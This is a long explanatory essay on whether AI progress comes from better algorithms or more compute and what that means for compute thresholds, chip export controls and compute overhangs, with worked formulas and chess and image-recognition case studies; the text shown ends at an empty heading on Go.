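# Better algorithms or more compute: what the sources of AI progress imply for compute thresholds, chip export controls and compute overhangs

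## Spending more compute and needing less of it

Compute is the computing power used to build and run an AI system. Developers combine it with data, which are the text, images and other examples a model learns from, and with algorithms, which are the procedures that determine the model's structure and how it learns. They can build a better model by using more compute, or by finding better algorithms or data that get more out of the compute they already have. Developers have done both for more than a decade, and how much each has contributed matters to governments because two of their main tools for controlling AI act only on compute.

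Compute is a practical target for controls. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) points out that data, algorithms and finished models are easy to copy and share, whereas chips are physical objects that officials can count and sellers can withhold. A large training run is also hard to hide because it takes thousands of specialised chips and a great deal of electricity, and a few firms dominate several steps in making the chips. The paper lists algorithmic progress among the things that could make compute controls less effective.

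Nearly all current AI systems are neural networks. A network holds a large set of adjustable numbers, its parameters, and training consists of feeding it examples and adjusting the parameters until its predictions improve. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is one addition or multiplication. For language models, researchers such as Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (*Algorithmic progress in language models*, 2024) use the approximation C ≈ 6ND, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens (the word fragments that make up the training text). The 6 stands for roughly two operations per parameter to process a token and four more to work out how each parameter should change. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens therefore takes about 6 × 10^24 FLOP. Training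 compute for the most compute-intensive models has grown about fivefold a year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Developers can also spend compute after training by letting a finished model work longer on each question, which the formula does not count.

Performance rises fairly regularly with training compute, a relationship called the compute-performance curve. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, estimated the curve from 809 language models and their scores on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge and reasoning. With developer and release period held constant, ten times the compute was associated with a rise of 0.79 in the log-odds of the score, which multiplies the odds by about 2.2. That would raise a score of 20% to about 36% and a score of 50% to about 69%, but a score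 of 90% by only five points. The curve is an average, and individual models can lie far from it. Even after allowing for developer and date, Mertens and colleagues found that models near the bottom of the efficiency range would have needed 41 times as much compute to match models near the top.

Dario Amodei, chief executive of the US developer Anthropic, gave a simpler picture in his January 2025 essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*. In his example, a model that costs $1M to train solves 20% of some set of coding tasks, a $10M model solves 40% and a $100M model solves 60%. A developer who pays for a higher score is moving along the curve, and each further 20 points multiplies the training cost by ten. An innovation that reduces the compute needed for a given performance shifts the curve. If it has a compute multiplier of 2, meaning that it halves the compute needed, the developer gets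 40% for $5M instead of $10M, or 60% for $50M instead of $100M.

A developer can use the gain to save money or to train a better model. With the twofold multiplier, a $100M budget achieves what would otherwise take $200M, which on Amodei's numbers raises the score from 60% to about 66%. He says companies nearly always choose the better model, because a more capable system is worth so much to them, and end up spending more on training as efficiency improves. He also reports that every leading company regularly finds multipliers, many of about 1.2, some of about 2 and occasionally one of about 10. If the gains are independent, they multiply, so thirteen multipliers of 1.2 give a combined gain of slightly more than 10. Amodei doesn't list the individual improvements, so outsiders can't check these sizes, and his essay argues for stricter export controls. The figures are therefore best read as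 an insider's rough impression.

His illustration is in dollars, which hides a difference that matters for policy. Some innovations reduce the number of operations in a run. Others keep the chips busy more of the time, which makes the run faster and cheaper without changing the number of operations. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, give the example of Flash Attention, a faster way of carrying out one of the central calculations in a language model. Innovations of the second kind make no difference to a law that counts operations, but a developer who is short of chips gets their full benefit.

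A shift can also come from better training data. In *pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models on combinations of the published model designs and public text collections of 2019 to 2025. They calculated each multiplier as the compute at which the reference combination reaches a given score, divided by the least compute at which the newer one reaches it. At 10^19 FLOP, the multiplier was 12.0 for improvements in data and 3.7 for improvements in model design. That is about 600,000 times less compute than the 6 × 10^24 FLOP in the example above, and Patel and Han suspect that careful data selection matters less for large models. They also think that design work helped mainly by keeping very large runs from breaking down. That kind of improvement extends the curve to the right, into amounts of compute that older designs could not use at all.

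### Effective compute and the slope of the curve

Researchers often combine the two routes into one quantity, effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the accumulated compute multipliers. If a developer trains a model with 10^25 FLOP, and methods have become ten times more efficient since some reference year, the effective compute is 10^26 FLOP in that year's terms. *From AGI to ASI*, a June 2026 paper, similarly treats a given stock of hardware with better algorithms as comparable to a larger stock without them.

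This works well as long as the multiplier is a single number, but it can vary with scale. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, illustrates the difference with two sketches. Both have capability on the vertical axis and training compute on the horizontal axis, where each mark is ten times the one before. The old method is a straight line that rises to the right. In the first sketch, which shows a scale-independent gain, the new method is a parallel line to the left of the old one. The horizontal gap between the lines is the compute multiplier, and it is constant. In the second sketch, which shows a scale-dependent gain, the new line is steeper, so the gap widens as compute increases and the innovation is worth more to a developer with a large budget than to one with a small budget.

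The table uses Amodei's numbers to show how much the distinction matters. It adds one row to his series and compares his twofold multiplier with a hypothetical method that is no better than the old one at $1M but gains 25 points, rather than 20, for each tenfold increase in spending.

| Score | Old method | Parallel shift, multiplier 2 | Steeper slope | Multiplier of the steeper method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
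| 20% | $1M | $0.5M | $1M | 1.0 |
| 40% | $10M | $5M | $6.3M | 1.6 |
| 60% | $100M | $50M | $40M | 2.5 |
| 80% | $1,000M | $500M | $250M | 4.0 |

Gundlach and colleagues treat the multiplier as a function of compute, f(C), defined so that the new method with compute C/f(C) matches the old method with compute C. For a parallel shift, f(C) is constant. For the steeper method in the table, f(C) is C^0.2, with C in millions of dollars, and it grows without limit as long as the lines stay straight.

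A researcher who tests both inventions on a $1M budget will keep the parallel shift and discard the steeper method, even though the steeper method needs only half as much money to reach the 80% level. A company that adopts the steeper method and keeps measuring itself against the old one will see its multiplier rise from 2.5 to 4 just by training a bigger model. A figure for effective compute therefore means little without the reference method and the scale. If a rule keeps everyone's training runs small, a parallel shift still gives its full factor, while a steeper slope gives only the gain available at the permitted size.

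Real methods differ in slope, at least in small experiments. Gundlach and colleagues compared the Transformer, the 2017 network design that current language models are based on, with the LSTM, an older design that processes text one token after another. The Transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM to reach a low level of prediction accuracy, and 29 times less to reach a higher one. Their models were tiny by commercial standards, so any estimate of the gap at commercial scale is an extrapolation.

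When a given result needs less compute, developers with modest budgets can achieve what only the richest could afford before. Catch-up progress is the yearly fall in the compute needed to reach an ability that some model already has. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) puts the fall in the training time needed to match GPT-2, a 2019 language model, at a factor of 700 by 2026. Progress at the frontier means reaching abilities that no model has yet. Mertens and colleagues attribute most of the top models' performance to the amount of compute used, and find that better technique matters much more for the smaller models that follow.

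Developers can also catch up through distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a more capable one. Epoch AI cites DistilBERT, a compressed copy of the early language model BERT, which kept 97% of BERT's capabilities and took about 3% of the compute to train. This looks like a more than thirtyfold gain in efficiency, but the usual count omits the compute used to train BERT, without which DistilBERT could not exist. Distillation therefore reduces the compute needed to reproduce an existing ability, but it doesn't give a developer whose largest model took 10^25 FLOP a way to surpass that model with another 10^25.

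### Thresholds, export controls and overhangs

A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which a law or agreement bans training or imposes duties, which may be as light as reporting the training run to an authority. The threshold is a proxy for what the finished model will be able to do, which nobody can observe before training. It is a good proxy only while a given ability keeps requiring about the same amount of compute. Suppose a treaty sets the threshold at 10^25 FLOP because some dangerous ability takes 2 × 10^25 FLOP with present methods. If better methods cut the compute needed tenfold, the same ability takes 2 × 10^24 FLOP, well under the threshold. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the power to restrain advanced AI, argues that governments would therefore have to keep lowering the threshold, and that dangerous training runs would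 eventually fit on small clusters of chips that no one monitors.

Chip export controls restrict named countries' ability to buy advanced AI chips or use them remotely. The United States tightened its controls in October 2022, and RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025) describes the H800, a chip that the US firm Nvidia designed to comply with them. A revision in October 2023 banned the H800 too. Export controls limit the total stock of chips that a country's developers can use for training, experiments and serving users, not the size of any single training run. A compute multiplier lets developers do more with that stock. If developers on both sides of the controls find the same scale-independent multiplier, the ratio of their effective compute stays the same, but the side with fewer chips reaches any given level of ability sooner than it would have without the multiplier.

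A compute overhang is existing compute that a better algorithm could quickly turn into much higher capability. Writers also use "hardware overhang" and "algorithmic overhang" to mean much the same thing, but usage is loose, and a forum post, *Taboo “compute overhang”*, advises people to define the term every time or drop it. AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* records an older sense, in which there would be enough hardware to run many copies of a powerful system when the software arrives. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* describes a different case, in which a government holds training compute down for some years and then lifts the limit, so that companies scale up all at once. The overhang discussed here needs no change of policy. On Amodei's numbers, a multiplier of 100 would add 40 points to a developer's score without the developer buying any more chips. It is hard to know in advance whether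 such an algorithm is within reach, or how large the overhang is, because both depend on an idea that nobody has had yet.

The history of the field gives some reason to take the possibility seriously. In several areas, learned methods have overtaken programs that experts engineered by hand, at a point called the crossover. Some of the inventions behind these methods took little compute to develop. Sastry and colleagues note that the inventors of the Transformer worked with about as much data and compute as had been available before. But if the slopes that Gundlach and colleagues measured hold at larger scales, exploiting the Transformer took a lot of compute, and a limit on compute would have held back most of its benefit. If past crossovers came from inventions that took little compute to develop, how effective would the two controls still be, and is a sudden jump in capability on existing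 chips likely?

The technical evidence comes from simple models of a falling curve, re-runs of old and new programs with equal compute, estimates of how fast compute requirements fall, and experiments that compare methods at several scales. The policy evidence comes from the legal record of compute thresholds, the results of Chinese developers under US export controls, and past cases and arguments relevant to compute overhangs.

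## What simple models say about thresholds and leads when the curve falls

When better methods cut the compute needed for a given performance, developers with small and large budgets both gain. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) presents a small model of what each gains. A developer invests i dollars in a training run. Hardware converts the money into a compute budget, b = f_h(i), and algorithms convert the budget into performance, p = f_a(b), so that p = f_a(f_h(i)). Both functions rise over time, because chips get cheaper and algorithms get better. Performance here means something directly measurable, such as prediction accuracy. A capability is something an AI model can do in the world, such as solving coding problems, and it may appear abruptly while performance rises smoothly.

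Rising efficiency has two effects. The access effect is that a given level of performance costs less each year, so more developers can reach it. For example, training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs, cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The performance effect is that a given investment yields better performance each year, so the largest spenders also reach higher performance than before. *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency* (2020), by Aaron Tucker, Markus Anderljung and Allan Dafoe, described both effects for training data, and Pilz and colleagues later applied them to compute.

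Pilz and colleagues then follow an unspecified "Capability X" through three kinds of developer: a large investor, a company with a moderate budget and an individual. They assume at first that each developer's spending stays constant, that all have the same algorithms, and that nobody can use a model someone else trained. They put no numbers on the curves, but an estimate from the US think tank CNAS can illustrate them. Its report *Future-Proofing Frontier AI Regulation* (2024) estimated that the cost of training to a given capability falls about a thousandfold in five years, or fourfold a year. Suppose Capability X would cost $300M today, and the three developers can spend $100M, $1M and $1,000. The large investor gets it after about ten months, the company after four years and the individual after nine.

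Pilz and colleagues use the term "critical period" for the time between the first developer's discovery of a dangerous ability and its spread to malicious or careless developers. In this example, it lasts a little over three years if the company is such a developer. Heim and Pilz, in *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities*, want governments to use this period to build defences, and in some cases to lengthen it by limiting irresponsible developers' access to compute. The fall in costs that gives the company Capability X also benefits the large investor, which by then has a hundred times the company's effective compute to look for a Capability Y.

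### How fast a fixed threshold ages

A threshold stated in FLOP ages because of better algorithms, not cheaper chips. If the compute needed for an ability falls by a factor g each year, an ability that takes C FLOP today takes C/g^t after t years. It slips under a threshold of T FLOP when

t = ln(C/T) / ln g.

Estimates of g vary widely, and *The Closing Window* gives a range from 3 to 60. The table applies the formula to an ability that needs 10^26 FLOP today. The last column shows when the requirement falls to 10^20 FLOP, which a very small developer could afford. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025) assumes about 10^17 FLOP per dollar, so a run of that size would cost about $1,000.

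| Yearly fall in required compute (g) | Years until 10^25 FLOP is enough | Years until 10^24 FLOP is enough | Years until 10^20 FLOP is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.1 | 4.2 | 12.6 |
| 10 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 6.0 |
| 60 | 0.56 | 1.1 | 3.4 |

A threshold's lifetime grows only with the logarithm of its safety margin, so lowering the threshold gains legislators little extra time. A threshold at a hundredth of the dangerous amount of compute lasts only twice as long as one at a tenth, and it catches many more harmless training runs. The uncertainty about g matters more than the choice of threshold. At g = 3, a tenfold margin lasts about two years, which could be longer than it takes to draft a law. At g = 60, it lasts less than seven months.

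A developer can't evade a compute threshold at will without giving up capability. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) points out that using less compute with the same algorithms produces a less capable model, and usually a less risky one. To train an equally capable model below the threshold, the developer has to wait for better algorithms or invent them.

Cheaper chips do matter to authorities who monitor computing clusters. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) puts algorithmic gains at about threefold a year and gains in hardware performance per dollar at 1.3-fold. Together, these gains cut the cost of reaching a given capability 3.9-fold a year. After about 20 months, inspectors who want to catch every training run that could reach that capability would have to search clusters that cost a tenth as much.

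### How much time a compute gap buys

Export controls are meant to leave a rival with less compute than the leader. Suppose the leader reaches an ability today and the rival has 1/k of the leader's compute. The rival's compute grows by a factor c each year while the compute needed for the ability falls by g, so the shortfall shrinks by a factor of c × g a year. The rival reaches the ability after

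t = ln k / ln(c × g).

With c = 1 this is the threshold formula again, since a binding legal cap leaves every developer with a fixed budget.

The faster effective compute grows, the shorter the lead that a tenfold compute advantage gives. Suppose a rival has a tenth of the leader's compute but the same algorithms, and both increase their compute fivefold a year. At g = 3, effective compute grows 15-fold a year and the rival is about 10 months behind. At g = 10, it grows 50-fold a year and the lag is about 7 months. Using Epoch AI's lower estimate of frontier compute growth, 4.2-fold a year since 2018, adds less than a month to either lag.

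At these rates, halving the rival's compute extends the leader's lead by only two to three months. Controls that keep the rival's compute from growing delay it much more. With fixed compute and g = 3, a rival that starts with a tenth of the leader's compute needs 2.1 years to match what the leader can do today. If the leader's compute keeps growing fivefold a year, the lag for each new ability then lengthens by about 18 months a year. CNAS considered an intermediate case in which the restricted developer can buy older chips but not better ones. It estimated that this would raise training costs about tenfold by 2027 and leave the developer two to three years behind if algorithms stayed public. The formula gives a similar lag. At CNAS's rate of algorithmic progress, a doubling every eight or nine months, it takes 27 to 30 months to offset a tenfold increase in training costs.

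All of this assumes that the rival learns of each new method as soon as the leader does. Pilz and colleagues doubt this, and expect knowledge of new methods to spread mainly through leaks, parallel discovery and staff who change employers. OpenAI published the architecture, data and algorithms of GPT-2 in 2019, but almost none of this for GPT-4 in 2023. If every method reaches the rival a year after the leader, the 10-month lag becomes 15 months and the 7-month lag becomes 14.

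Faster algorithmic progress (a higher g) shortens the rival's lag when algorithms are shared, but lengthens it when the leader keeps them completely secret. Suppose the leader stops sharing today and the rival finds nothing on its own, so that only its growing compute helps it. An ability that the leader reaches a year from now will take the rival another 25 months if g is 3, and 34 months if g is 10. Real cases lie between complete sharing and complete secrecy, and the rival may be the one with the secret, in which case a private multiplier of 10 would cancel a tenfold shortage of compute.

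Leading developers already seem to differ in efficiency. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) notes that OpenAI's GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4, performed similarly and used about a fifth of the training compute. If both firms had been on the same smoothly falling curve, Grok 4 would have needed only about 10% more compute than GPT-5 at g = 3, and about 40% more even at g = 60. Most of the fivefold gap must come from something else, and the firms' private methods are an obvious candidate. The compute figures are rough, however, because the firms haven't disclosed them.

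### When the gain depends on scale

The formulas so far use the same g for everyone, which is wrong for gains that grow with compute, like the one Gundlach and colleagues measured for the Transformer. Suppose a year's inventions multiply effective compute by a factor that doubles with each tenfold rise in compute. The factor for a run of 10^26 FLOP is then eight times the factor for a run of 10^23. If the larger run gains a factor of 10, the smaller one gains only 1.25, and a thousandfold gap in compute becomes an eight-thousandfold gap in effective compute.

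The next table repeats the earlier calculations for an ability that takes 10^26 FLOP today. In the third column, each year's inventions give every developer a multiplier of 10. In the fourth, the multiplier is 10 at 10^26 FLOP and halves with each tenfold reduction in the size of the run.

| Largest run the developer can afford now | Developer's compute | Time to reach the ability, scale-independent gain | Time to reach the ability, scale-dependent gain |
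|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | Fixed | 12 months | 17 months |
| 10^25 FLOP | Grows fivefold a year | 7 months | 8 months |
| 10^23 FLOP | Fixed | 3 years | 31 years |
| 10^23 FLOP | Grows fivefold a year | 21 months | 28 months |

The rows with fixed compute also show how long a legal cap of that size lasts. If the gain depends on scale, a cap at 10^25 FLOP lasts five months longer, and a cap at 10^23 FLOP lasts for decades because new methods hardly help at that scale. The poorest developers are in the same position even without a cap. Developers whose compute is growing lose much less, since they soon reach a scale where the multiplier is larger. So when gains depend on scale, a chip embargo takes away compute and also much of the benefit of new algorithms, but only if it keeps the target's compute from growing.

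The 31-year figure is extremely sensitive to the assumed slope. *GATE* (2025), which describes an economic model of AI automation, gives a hypothetical example of a much gentler slope, in which an innovation saves a factor of 2 for a model with 10^5 parameters and a factor of 10 for one with 10^15. If training data grows in step with parameters, the two models differ in compute by a factor of 10^20, and the multiplier rises by about 8% for each tenfold increase in compute. With that slope, a cap at 10^23 FLOP would last 3.4 years, barely longer than if the multiplier did not depend on scale. A multiplier can also shrink with scale, as Patel and Han suspect happens with careful data selection. In that case, low caps would become outdated faster than high ones, and small developers would gain on larger ones.

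### Jumps, ceilings and defenders

A constant g implies steady progress, but inventions arrive unevenly. If a method with a multiplier of 10 appears in a single month, it uses up the whole margin between 10^26 and 10^25 FLOP, which a regulator assuming g = 3 expected to last 2.1 years. If the method is public, a rival with a tenth of the leader's compute can also match everything the leader could do before the invention, once the rival has retrained. Any critical period still running for that rival then ends early. The leader can use the same method to move ahead again, so the lag for later abilities returns to its previous length.

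Leaders keep their advantage only while better performance is worth having. Programs that read handwritten digits passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, and nobody gains much from a better one. Pilz and colleagues treat such ceilings as a complication. In *Meek Models*, Gundlach and colleagues make a ceiling the centre of their argument. They compare a leader with a developer who always spends $1,000, and measure each by loss, the error in predicting the next piece of text, for which lower is better. Loss follows

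L = 1070 × C^(−0.155) + 1.7,

where C is effective compute and 1.7 is a floor that no amount of compute can breach. Algorithms improve 2.8-fold a year and hardware 1.4-fold for both developers, and the leader also raises its spending about 3.6-fold a year.

The leader and the small developer start level. On these numbers, the leader's advantage in loss peaks at about 0.20 after a little over three years and then shrinks. After ten years it is down to about 0.09, even though the leader is spending more than 300,000 times as much as the small developer. Gundlach and colleagues call the years of large advantage a "governance window", when rules can target a few firms, and they conclude that restricting compute may not stop frontier abilities from becoming ubiquitous.

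The result assumes that a small difference in loss means a small difference in ability, but there are good reasons to doubt this. If a task requires several correct steps in a row, small differences in accuracy compound, so the leader's advantage lasts longer in the same simple model. Gundlach and colleagues also make exceptions for contests, in which one side looks for the situations its opponent handles worst, and for models that learn by trial and error or from their own synthetic data, which can go beyond imitating human text. Pilz and colleagues expect that in trading or litigation a slightly better model can take most of the reward. Convergence in predicting ordinary text is therefore weak evidence that models will converge in cyberattacks or military uses, which involve opponents.

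Whether a lead protects anyone depends on what defenders can do with it. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) proposes devices on AI chips that would report or restrict the chips' use. It rejects the objection that falling compute requirements defeat compute governance. Aarne and Petrie argue that the advances that help small developers usually help the largest ones too, and that those with the most compute can use their better models to build countermeasures. They conclude that an agreement need only govern the frontier as it moves, with thresholds that governments renegotiate over time.

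This is plausible for software flaws, which a stronger model can find and a firm can fix before a weaker model exploits them. It is less plausible for biology, where Pilz and colleagues warn that even a very capable protein model may not find a cure for a toxic agent designed with a somewhat weaker one. Some of these models also need little compute. Pilz and colleagues put AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's protein-structure model, at 10^20 FLOP, about a thousandth of GPT-3's training compute. *The Closing Window* focuses on systems that could cause a catastrophe even if someone else has a better one, and against those a lead helps only by giving others time to prepare.

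### Stopping an ability or keeping a lead

Compute controls can keep everyone from reaching a fixed ability or keep some developers ahead of others. A scale-independent gain that everyone shares does the most damage to the first purpose, because the compute needed for the ability falls below any fixed threshold on the schedule in the first table, however the law divides compute among developers. It does less damage to a lead, because the ratio of effective compute between developers stays the same, although that ratio amounts to fewer months. A scale-dependent gain can leave a low cap effective for much longer. It also widens the gap between developers with more compute and those with less, which helps those who want to keep a lead and hurts those who hoped that small developers would catch up. It makes little difference to a high cap. In the example above, it kept a cap of 10^25 FLOP effective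 for five more months. A secret gain helps whichever side has it and leaves a regulator unable to tell how much of the threshold's margin remains.

The two purposes also require a threshold to move in opposite directions. If a threshold starts at 10^26 FLOP, with g = 3 and frontier compute growing fivefold a year, a government that wants to stop a fixed ability must lower it to about 10^25 FLOP after two years. A government that wants to oversee only the leading developers must instead raise it to 2.5 × 10^27 FLOP, more than two hundred times as high.

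## Past crossovers, tested by running old and new programs at equal compute

A compute threshold or a lead in chips lasts much longer if better methods help mainly those who have a lot of compute. We can check whether past inventions did so by running an old program and a newer one on equal compute and comparing their performance, or by reducing the newer program's compute until the two perform equally. Hobbyists and researchers have done this for chess, image recognition and Go. Their results are good evidence of how much compute it takes to use an invention, but much weaker evidence of how much it took to find it. Both amounts matter for compute controls, because a developer who copies a published method needs only enough compute to use it, while one who needs a new method also needs compute for the search.

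### Chess

In May 1997, IBM's Deep Blue, a supercomputer with 30 processors and 480 special-purpose chess chips, beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in a six-game match. Its strength came mostly from computing power. In 2019, a forum user called hippke tested how much hardware a better program would have needed, and published the results in 2020 as *Measuring hardware overhang*. The test used Stockfish 8, a free chess engine from 2016 that has no neural network.

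A chess engine searches through possible sequences of moves and scores the positions it reaches. In 10,000 simulated matches, hippke had Stockfish 8 play slower versions of itself and several older engines, and varied the number of positions it could examine. hippke then converted positions into millions of instructions per second (MIPS) and matched those speeds to processors from different years. Playing strength is measured in Elo, and a player rated 200 Elo above an opponent can expect to take about 76% of the points in a match.

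Stockfish 8 reached Kasparov's level, about 2850 Elo, at 68 MIPS. That is roughly the speed of a 100 MHz Intel 486, a desktop processor from 1994. At its widest, the gap between Stockfish 8 and earlier desktop programs was two to three orders of magnitude in compute, or a little over ten years of hardware progress.

The dates are less certain than the size of the gap. *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*, hippke's 2021 repeat of the work, moved the hardware a modern program would need to reach Kasparov's level to about 1997, and found that programs of the time reached that level on desktops in about 2006. But a table in the same post suggests that a 75 MHz Pentium of 1995 would have been enough. In the table, Stockfish 8 reaches 2850 at about 83,000 positions a move, which is 3,700 a second at the 22.5 seconds a move that hippke assumed, and hippke lists 6,200 a second for the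 Pentium. Deep Blue's strength is uncertain too. In *Rating Computer Science Via Chess*, the computer scientist Kenneth Regan, who rates players by the quality of their moves instead of their results, puts Deep Blue's play in the 1997 match at 2850, give or take 190. He warns that games between computers don't connect to the human rating scale. He also reports a simpler test, in which an engine on a smartphone trounced a ten-year-old engine running on hardware fifty times faster.

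The gap shrinks on very slow machines, where no algorithm can do much. Stockfish 8 loses more strength from a cut in compute when it has little to begin with. Searching a sixteenth as many positions per move lowers its rating by 97 points if it starts from 17.5 million positions, and by 899 if it starts from 68,000. Engines built on neural networks do worse on old hardware. By hippke's estimate, Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine that learned by playing itself, would reach a rating of about 3000 on a 200 MHz Pentium, and Stockfish 8 would need about half as much compute for the same rating. Some older machines could not run a large network at all.

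Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, saw two possible explanations for such results. A new engine may be better at any amount of compute, or its developers may have adapted it to bigger computers. In *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?*, he offered up to $10,000 for an experiment with two matches. The first would measure how many times less compute the new engine needs to beat the old engine running on old hardware. The second would measure how many times more compute the old engine needs to compete with the new engine running on new hardware. If the second ratio is much larger, a good part of the progress came from adapting engines to bigger computers.

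For the second match, which is easier to document, *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* (hippke, 2021) ran Rebel 6, a strong commercial engine of the mid-1990s, against Stockfish 13, which included a small neural network. When each engine examined 17.5 million positions a move, Rebel drew 18 of 1,911 games and lost the rest. Rebel played on level terms only when it examined 16 million positions a move to Stockfish's 20,000, or 800 times as many.

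hippke's figures allow only an estimate for the old hardware. Rebel had a rating of 2415 on a 90 MHz Pentium, where hippke's figure for its search is 90,000 positions a move. Stockfish 8 needs about 16,000 to reach that rating, a factor of about 6. However, 90,000 looks low for tournament play, which allows about three minutes a move. In that time, Stockfish 8 could examine about 1.3 million positions on the same chip, or 85 times what it needs to match Rebel. These estimates mix two rating lists, and the work per position differs between engines. Still, both factors are far below 800, and below the factor of about 500 that the same table implies for Stockfish 8 on modern hardware. The compute multiplier in chess therefore seems to have grown considerably with the amount of compute.

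Regan's account of chess search suggests why. A typical position has between 30 and 40 legal moves, so the number of positions grows exponentially as an engine looks further ahead. Alpha-beta pruning, the classic technique, skips moves that provably can't affect the choice, but each extra half-move of depth still multiplies the work by about six. Modern engines add two riskier shortcuts. They search unpromising moves less deeply, and they abandon a line if the opponent would still be losing after moving twice in a row. These shortcuts bring the factor below two. The ratio of the older engine's work to the newer engine's therefore at least triples with each further half-move, although the newer engine's playing strength gains less because the shortcuts sometimes miss things. This gain is scale-dependent, and a limit on compute would have held back much of it.

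Over shorter periods, software and hardware have contributed about equally. Stockfish 3, from 2013, needs about 32 times as much compute to match Stockfish 13, from 2021. That is an average software gain of about 1.5 times a year, well below the low end of *The Closing Window*'s range for AI, which is three times a year. Good desktop processors became eight times faster over the same period, enough to close half of the rating gap between the two versions on an independent list. Over 25 years, hardware accounts for only about a fifth of the rating gain in hippke's comparison. Each doubling of compute adds fewer points than the last, so hippke doubts that any fixed percentage is meaningful.

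None of these figures includes the compute that developers used to improve Stockfish. Regan notes that engine builders now set the weights of their scoring formulas through massive testing. According to hippke, Stockfish's developers test code changes by playing thousands of very fast games. Ten thousand one-minute games take a modern processor core about a week. At the speeds hippke gives, a 1995 Pentium would need about six years to search as many positions. Developers of the time could have tested with shallower searches, but a change that helps a shallow search may not help a deep one.

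Some progress did not need newer hardware. In the forum post *The future of computer chess*, Czub lists four engines by Ed Schröder, who wrote Rebel. All four ran on the same 5 MHz chip, and their ratings rose from 1734 to 1950. In Czub's account, the next improvements, such as tables for storing positions already searched, came only with chips that could address more memory. Regan gives an example in which the idea came decades before the hardware. Programmers had discussed since the late 1950s how to represent a chessboard as a set of 64-bit numbers. The idea took almost no resources to find, but it became clearly the best method only with 64-bit processors.

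### Image recognition

In 1989, Yann LeCun and colleagues trained a neural network to read handwritten digits from postal codes. Training took three days on a workstation. In 2022, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy rebuilt the network and trained it on a laptop in 90 seconds. The original data seem to be lost, so he used similar images. His copy misread 4.1% of the test digits, compared with 5.0% in 1989. He then added later training methods without changing the network's size.

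A newer measure of error and a newer procedure for adjusting the parameters reduced misreadings to 3.6%. Shifting the training images by up to a pixel cut them to 2.2%. Karpathy then added dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, and a simpler response function for the network's units, which brought misreadings down to 1.6%. The final version made 80 passes through the data instead of 23, so the test was not quite at equal compute. Training that version in 1989 would have taken almost twelve days. But Karpathy checked that extra passes alone did little for the original method, so most of the 60% fall in errors came from the inventions.

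LeCun's group could therefore have used these methods on its own workstation, but finding them would have been harder, because a hundred three-day training runs take most of a year. Karpathy's laptop could do them in two and a half hours, and he already knew which ideas had worked. Other famous inventions would not have helped in 1989. Karpathy describes residual connections, which let information skip layers, and batch normalisation, which keeps the values inside a network in a steady range, as relevant mainly to much larger networks. A miniature vision transformer, a more recent type of network, did worse than the 1989 design. Training on seven times as many images reduced the error to 2.7% with the old method and 1.25% with the new ones. Karpathy thought further gains would have required a bigger computer.

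The crossover in image recognition came in 2012, when AlexNet won the annual ImageNet competition for classifying photographs. AlexNet was a much larger network of the same general type, and its inventors trained it on two consumer graphics processors (GPUs). Three years later, training it took 75 hours on a single GPU, according to *Learning both Weights and Connections for Efficient Neural Networks* (2015). Training AlexNet was cheap by the standards of 2012, but it still took about 3 × 10^17 operations, several million times as many as the 1989 network. The 1989 workstation would have needed tens of thousands of years to do it. LeCun (2019), in *Deep Learning Hardware*, writes that the available hardware and software tools have greatly influenced progress in neural networks.

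The period after the crossover is better documented. In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Hernandez and Brown (2020) trained a series of later designs and counted the operations each needed to match AlexNet's 79.1% top-5 accuracy, the share of images for which the correct label is among the network's five best guesses. The compute needed fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019, halving about every 16 months. Chips improving at their traditional rate would have given an 11-fold gain over the same period. The best of the newer designs, EfficientNet-b0, needed four passes through the data instead of AlexNet's 90, and about half as many operations per pass.

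The figure of 44 depends on several choices. AlexNet had almost reached its final accuracy after 62 passes, and if its training had stopped there, the factor would be 30. For most of the newer networks, Hernandez and Brown also smoothed the schedule by which training slows down, which often raised the measured gain two- to fourfold. They attribute the progress to several inventions, including batch normalisation, residual connections and sparser designs, but don't measure each one's share. EfficientNet came partly from automated architecture search, in which a program tries out many designs. Hernandez and Brown count only the final training run, so their total leaves out the compute used in that search.

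Unlike the chess results, theirs give little sign that the gains grew with scale. The compute needed to reach a higher accuracy, 92.9%, fell tenfold in about four years, at nearly the same yearly rate. At least one design was an exception. VGG-11, from 2014, needed about 1.4 times as much compute as AlexNet to match its accuracy, but eventually reached 87%. A developer with only as much compute as AlexNet used would have had no reason to choose it.

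Measuring the crossover itself would require an estimate of how much compute the hand-engineered systems of 2012 would have needed to match AlexNet, if they could have matched it at all. Neither the 44-fold fall nor Karpathy's rerun provides that estimate, and Hernandez and Brown did not attempt one because it is hard to do. They suspect that the invention that first makes an ability possible often saves more compute than all the refinements that follow, perhaps a factor of 100 or more. For example, they guess that a 2013 network for playing Atari games, simply scaled up, could have needed at least a thousand times as much compute as AlphaGo to play Go equally well.

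### Go

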